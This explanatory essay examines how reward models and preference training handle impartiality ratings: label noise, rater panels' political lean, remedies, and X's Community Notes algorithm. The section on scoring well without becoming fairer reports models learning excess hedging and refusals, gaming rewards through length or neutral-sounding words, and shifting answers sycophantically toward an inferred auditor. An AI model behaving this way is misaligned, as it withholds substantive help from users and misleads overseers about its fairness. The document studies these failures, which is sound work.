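Finally, the model in training writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular shortcut, trains on the pairs without a separate reward model but relies on the same formula.

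*Hidden Consensus* (2026) points out that the standard procedure pools everyone's judgments into one score. Because the score doesn't show who preferred what, a split between two political camps looks the same as a split between careful and careless raters.

### Random error weakens the signal

Suppose 90% of careful raters would prefer answer A, but haste and misreading flip 20% of the labels at random. The share of labels that favor A is then

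0.90 × 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.74

The log-odds fall from 2.20 to 1.05. The gap is less than half its proper size, but A still scores higher. With enough labels, A would score higher at any flip rate below 50%.

The smaller gap matters when impartiality is weighed against another quality. If the developer adds the impartiality score to a helpfulness score on which B leads by 1.5, A scores higher overall with clean labels (2.20 against 1.5), but B does with noisy ones (1.05 against 1.5). A developer who knew the flip rate could correct for it, since (0.74 − 0.20) / (1 − 2 × 0.20) recovers the original 0.90. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) tests noise-corrected training with 0%, 20% and 40% of labels flipped. But nobody knows the flip rate for impartiality, because there are no known correct labels to check the ratings against.

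Researchers who flipped labels on purpose mostly found what the arithmetic predicts. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024), reward models ranked answers about as accurately as before until 30% to 40% of labels were wrong, but their predicted probabilities moved toward 50% at much lower error rates. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) measured the gap directly and found that swapping 16% of labels halved the average gap in one small reward model, while a larger one needed 33%. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), replacing half the labels with arbitrary ones lowered the reward model's score on a standard test only from 0.843 to 0.757.

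*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024) is less reassuring. It tested trained models on summaries and dialogue and concluded that their performance can be highly sensitive to preference noise. The results may be compatible, because an accuracy test checks only which of two answers scores higher, whereas training also uses the size of the gap, which noise shrinks before it changes the order.

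*Aligning to Illusions* also found that a reward model's scores rose more consistently with answer length when the labels were noisy. When half the labels were swapped, so that they carried no information, the correlation between score and length was 0.39, compared with 0.16 for clean labels. A developer with a very unreliable panel could therefore train a model to be long-winded while believing that the training made it fair.

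Removing a few bad raters probably won't solve the problem. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) measured how consistently people rated similar items and found that consistency varied continuously, with no separate group of careless raters to remove.

None of these experiments used impartiality ratings. They provide good evidence about random error in general, but little about errors that raters share.

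### A shared leaning does not average out

Now suppose a model writes two equally fair answers about rent caps, one that opens with the tenants' case and one that opens with the landlords'. Raters on the left choose the tenants-first version 80% of the time, and raters on the right choose it 20% of the time. If the panel is 70% left and 30% right, the share of choices for tenants-first is

0.70 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.62

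The correct figure is 50%. With 100 labels, the 95% confidence interval around an estimate of 62% is about 52% to 72%. With 10,000 labels, it is 61% to 63%. Adding labels reduces random error but not the bias from recruitment, so the reward model learns that bias more precisely.

Optimization can then enlarge the tilt. In the ideal case, training with the usual penalty for drifting from the original model multiplies the original odds of two answers by exp(gap / β), where the gap is 0.49 here and β is the strength of the penalty. At β = 0.1, a common setting, a model that originally wrote the two versions equally often would write the tenants-first version 99% of the time. Real training stops short of this ideal but shifts the odds in the same direction.

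Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, tested for this kind of amplification. They took 200 survey questions on which the most common Democratic answer differed from the most common Republican one and trained three small open models on half of them, varying the Democratic share of the training answers from 0% to 100% in ten-point steps. On the questions in the training data, the models were on average about 12 points more one-sided than their data, out of a possible 25. On the other questions, the models also leaned toward the better-represented party, but less strongly. Letting the models reason before answering mostly removed the amplification, though their answers still followed the partisan mix of the training data.

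Training on balanced data did not reliably correct a model that was already slanted. A second round of plain imitation on evenly mixed answers worked, but DPO on the same data barely changed the models, and strongly slanted ones needed a clear majority of answers from the opposing party to shift. The slant also passed to smaller models trained only on a slanted model's answers to math and general knowledge questions. Liu and colleagues trained on opinions, not impartiality verdicts, so the 12-point figure won't apply to a panel like the BBC's. But the experiment shows that a developer shouldn't expect to undo the effects of a lopsided panel by adding a balanced one later.

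Real raters' politics can also affect a model trained on their ratings. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate answers on gender-related topics. They trained separate versions of seven models on ratings from liberals and from conservatives. The liberal-trained versions scored about five percentage points higher on emotional awareness. Raters within each group had low agreement on toxicity (alpha of 0.39 among liberals and 0.33 among conservatives), so a group's leaning can affect a model even when its members don't agree closely.

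#### When data cleaning removes the minority

Using the majority label is a standard remedy for random error, but it makes a shared leaning worse. If five raters drawn from the 70–30 panel vote on each pair, the tenants-first answer wins 72% of the time. With 101 raters, it wins 99% of the time.

The other is automatic correction. *RLTHF* (2025) flipped the labels that a trained model disagreed with, which came to 25% of one widely used dataset and 20% of another, and models trained on the flipped labels did better. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) likewise improved a reward model by flipping the 20% of labels with the weakest support. This makes sense when the flipped labels are mistakes. On the rent answers, a model fitted to the 70–30 panel would prefer tenants-first, so automatic correction would flip the 38% of labels that disagree and make the dataset unanimous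 but wrong.

### Truthfulness and political lean

Rewarding only accuracy may still give a model a political lean. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) trained reward models of three sizes on four collections of true and false statements, such as science questions and facts from Wikipedia. They first removed the little political content they could find. The models then scored 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements on matched topics. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and collection, the left-leaning statements scored higher on average, and larger models usually favored them more strongly. Three existing reward models trained on ordinary human preferences also favored left-leaning statements.

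The lean was strong on climate, energy and labor unions, and reversed on taxes. To test whether writing style might explain it, Fulay and colleagues checked whether a simple model of word sequences showed the same pattern. It did for only one of the four collections, and they did not settle on a cause. The paired statements were matched for topic but not for truth, so some of the lean on climate may reflect a preference for accurate statements. That explanation works less well for labor unions, where much of the dispute is about values.

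These were small models by current standards, and a chatbot's makers train it on much more than facts. Later work supports the broader concern about reward models. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) compared reward models' scores with the opinions of different social groups and found that the models consistently favored the same groups, with a rank correlation of 0.67 between models. Using a second company's reward model as a check may therefore reproduce the first one's preferences.

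*On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) goes further by arguing that models trained to be safe and honest will lean left whatever their makers do. The evidence for a fixed lean is weaker than that title implies. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) found a left lean in all six models it tested when the prompt gave no hint of who was asking. When the asker seemed to be a conservative Republican, the answers moved right, and these shifts were about eight times as large as shifts to the left. A panel that rates only answers to anonymous questions will miss these shifts, and so will any reward model trained on its ratings.

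### How a model can score well without being fairer

When a model is trained on a score, any feature that raises the score becomes more common, whether or not it makes answers fairer. Four such shortcuts come up repeatedly in discussions of impartiality, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) report that training a model on balanced tone alone pushes it toward hedging, with more caveats, refusals and both-sides phrasing. They measure sentiment consistency, which is high when a model's tone and framing are alike for matched subjects on the left and right, such as socialism and capitalism. They also measure helpfulness consistency, which is high when the model gives both subjects a direct, substantial answer. They found a trade-off between the two even without training, when they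 gave Claude Opus 4.7 the even-handedness instructions that Anthropic uses on its website. Sentiment consistency rose from 39% to 51%, and helpfulness consistency fell from 64% to 52%.

Refusal is the extreme version, since it treats both sides alike. Phan and colleagues list it among the results of rewarding balance alone, but they don't separate its effect from that of hedging. Of the Claude models they tested, the older Claude 3 Opus had the most balanced tone (49%) but by far the least helpful answers (24%).

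So far there is only an argument, not evidence, that training on impartiality ratings could produce false balance on settled facts. Suppose a panel compares an answer that says vaccines don't cause autism with one that says experts disagree. If enough raters think impartiality means presenting both views, the false answer will score higher, and training will teach the model to do the same on other questions. Phan and colleagues reward answers that fall midway between a left-leaning sample and a right-leaning one. They expect this not to affect points of consensus, and they excluded purely scientific disputes from training. They also acknowledge that the midpoint of an issue isn't necessarily the consensus position. Testing the model on settled questions before and after training would show whether they are right.

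The claim that training on these ratings would teach a model to avoid flagged words also rests on argument, with some indirect evidence. If raters often flag "alarming", a reward model will learn that the word lowers the score, and the trained model will stop using it. The rent answer could then use milder language but keep its one-sided selection of facts. Reward models do pick up surface features, as the effect of length in *Aligning to Illusions* shows. An AI grader as lenient as GPT-5 was in Anthropic's test would also reward answers for merely sounding neutral.

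### Attempts to train for even-handedness

Anthropic has trained its models on political even-handedness since early 2024. It writes descriptions of character traits and rewards answers that fit them. One trait is to answer so that nobody could identify the model as either conservative or liberal. Others are to avoid one-sided political rhetoric and to respect traditional values alongside progressive ones. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) says that this training continues. The finished models score around 95% on even-handedness, but Anthropic gives no score for the same model without the trait training, so these scores don't show how much the training contributed.

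Phan and colleagues do report before-and-after results. They trained Qwen3-14B, a small open model from China, on about 1,000 prompts, with a reward designed to discourage evasion. On half the prompts, an AI grader rates an answer's slant from 1 to 5. An answer at the midpoint gets 4 points, one a step away gets 2, and one at either extreme gets 1. The system then triples these points if the answer is helpful, leaves them unchanged if it is evasive, and sets them to zero if it is broken. A balanced, helpful answer therefore gets 12 points, while a balanced but evasive one gets 4, less than the 6 for a helpful answer with a slight slant. On the other half, the reward depends only on helpfulness.

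| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment consistency | 21% | 62% |
| Helpfulness consistency | 52% | 95% |
| Anthropic's even-handedness test | 82% | 98% |

These are large gains, and the trained model beat every larger commercial model in the comparison. Its policy preferences also moved toward the center, from −8.1 to −5.0 on a scale where Joe Biden scores −9.4 and Mitt Romney 9.5. This is evidence that a model's lean can change, although most of it remained.

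Gemini 3.1 Pro graded answers during training, and GPT-5.5 graded the results in the table. When Phan and colleagues repeated the test with three other graders, the trained model came first under all of them. Its sentiment consistency was lower under Gemini (57%) than under GPT-5.5 (62%), so it doesn't seem to have learned only to score well with Gemini. But no human panel took part, and the four graders could share the same standard of balance. Gemini also wrote the left-leaning and right-leaning samples that define the midpoint, and Phan and colleagues warn that any asymmetry between the samples will shift what the trained model treats as balanced. Some test pairs are also loosely matched, so a model that treats Karl Marx and Adam Smith differently may be responding to real differences between them.

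Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, asked whether a model can learn fairness from openly slanted feedback. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on articles written from progressive and conservative perspectives, and labeled each prompt with the article's perspective. At test time they used the label "UNBIASED", which had never appeared in training. The model was even-handed on 64.8% of Anthropic's paired prompts, compared with 49.8% for a model trained on the same articles without labels. Shuffling the labels removed the benefit, so the extra text alone didn't help.

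The untrained model scored 82.0%, although it refused more often. The slanted articles therefore lowered the score by 32 points, and honest labels restored 15 of them. Labels reduce the damage from biased feedback, but avoiding that feedback would have been better. Harris and colleagues also caution that the grader may have favored writing from its own family, since one Claude model wrote the training articles and another graded the results.

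### Comparing the remedies

The same remedies have different effects in the rent example and the random-error example. The table shows the share of training labels that favor answer A, which is the better answer, and the share that favor the tenants-first version, which is no better than its rival.

| Method | Answer A (higher is better) | Tenants-first (50% is correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Use every rating separately | 74% | 62% |
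| Take the majority of five raters | 89% | 72% |
| Give each political camp equal weight | 74% | 50% |

Having several raters per item helps with errors caused by haste and misreading, but it helps with political bias only if the developer knows each rater's political leaning and uses that information.

Ali and colleagues provide the best direct comparison of ways to handle disagreement. They trained models to be less toxic using the same ratings in five different forms. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242 on their scale, averaging the ratings by 0.229, taking the majority by 0.158, and keeping only the items on which all raters agreed by 0.039. They conclude that disagreement carries useful information. The amount of data probably explains part of the difference, since raters disagreed on about 85% of items and requiring full consensus discards all of those. But averaging leaves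 one label per item and did nearly as well as keeping every rating, so quantity can't be the whole explanation. An average preserves some information about how strongly raters felt, which a majority label discards. The ranking of methods might not hold for political answers, because most people agree on what makes an answer more or less toxic but not on what makes it more or less impartial.

Newer reward models are designed to preserve the spread of opinion. If four raters score one answer 4, 4, 4 and 4 for fairness on a seven-point scale and another 7, 7, 1 and 1, both average 4, even though the raters agree that the first is mediocre and are sharply divided on the second. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) surveys models that predict a spread as well as an average. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) presents a model that can predict several separate clusters of ratings,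 which it did more often for answers that actually polarized people. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) fits a small set of reward functions that together reproduce the split in preferences, without using the raters' identities.

A developer can use these methods to identify divisive answers but still has to decide what to do about them. The developer could train for the highest average rating, for the approval of the less satisfied camp, or for the smallest split between camps, and each rule would produce a different model.

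A second panel can expose a failure in training, though it doesn't improve the training itself. Its members rate the trained model's answers but supply none of the training labels. If the reward model's scores keep rising while the second panel sees no improvement, the trained model has probably learned to raise its score without becoming more impartial. The second panel's members have to differ from the first's in politics and in training, or they will approve of the same mistakes. The separate grader that Phan and colleagues used is a cheap version of this check.

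### Community Notes: rewarding approval across camps

Community Notes, a system on the social network X, combines some of these ideas on a very large scale. Users write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other users rate the notes as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X shows a note to the public only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Meta has modeled its own program on Community Notes.

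The algorithm predicts the rating that user *u* will give note *n*:

r̂ᵤₙ = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here μ is the general level of ratings and iᵤ is how generously the user tends to rate. The user's position on a single axis of disagreement is fᵤ, and the note's position is fₙ. If both positions have the same sign, their product is positive and raises the predicted rating. The term iₙ is the approval that neither generosity nor a shared position explains. According to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026), X labels a note helpful if iₙ is at least 0.40.

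*Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) explains that the algorithm estimates the users' viewpoints and the notes' scores together from the ratings alone, without data on which party anyone supports. The fit penalizes large values, and the penalty on iₙ is five times the penalty on the positions. The algorithm therefore attributes approval to a shared viewpoint where it can, and a note needs support from both ends of the axis to get a high iₙ.

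A simplified example omits the penalties and has seven users at −1 on the axis and three at +1. All ten users are equally generous, and μ is 0.30.

| | Average rating from the seven | Average rating from the three | Plain average | fₙ | iₙ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Note B | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.76 | −0.40 | 0.30 |

Note B has the higher plain average because the larger camp rates it highly. The algorithm attributes much of that support to the note's position, so it publishes Note A and holds back Note B. The same calculation would stop the larger camp from tilting the scores of the rent answers. If each version gets 0.8 from one camp and 0.2 from the other, both have an iₙ of 0.20, whatever the size of the camps.

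*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposes using iₙ as the reward for training models to write notes, an approach called "reinforcement learning from community feedback." It is a research agenda and doesn't report a trained model. A developer could in principle do the same with impartiality ratings of chatbot answers, but would need very different data from what most panels collect, because the algorithm can place raters on an axis only if they rate many of the same items. X has about 3 million notes and 1.5 million raters, whereas Forum AI had two experts for its neutrality answers and the broadcasters usually had one journalist per answer.

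The penalty on iₙ keeps scores low for notes with few ratings. This protects against flukes and small coordinated groups, but it also delays good notes, even at X's scale. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) examined 529,847 notes that had met every core requirement except the 0.40 threshold. About a third would have passed if more people had rated them the same way.

A single axis also leaves out other divisions. According to *Two Fault Lines* (2026), X uses only one axis to avoid fitting noise and expects to add more as the data grow. People who agree about rent caps may disagree about Gaza. If domestic politics dominates the axis, their joint approval of a note about the war would count for less than it should.

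Raters can also try to game the result. *Gaming Consensus* (2026) studies coordinated manipulation of such systems and reports that X has added defenses, including a check for groups that rate together. A rater could vote with the opposing camp on unrelated notes until the system places them in that camp, then approve a favored note as an apparent opponent. X's incentives create a subtler problem. *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) reports that users who marked a note helpful may receive negative feedback if its iₙ ends up below −0.05. This discourages careless rating, but it also gives people a reason to guess the eventual consensus instead of reporting what they think.

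The method can't detect what both camps overlook. *Community Notes* (2025), a study of the program in several languages, points out that bridging algorithms do nothing about bias by omission. It also cites early evidence that the notes X publishes tend to be accurate, at least in some domains. Accurate statements that one camp dislikes are harder to handle. If half the raters reject a correct note about climate change, its iₙ will be low and X won't publish it. An impartiality score should give each side roughly this power to withhold approval on questions of values, but on questions of fact it lets either side block a true statement. A developer who trained on these scores would therefore need a separate reward for accuracy.
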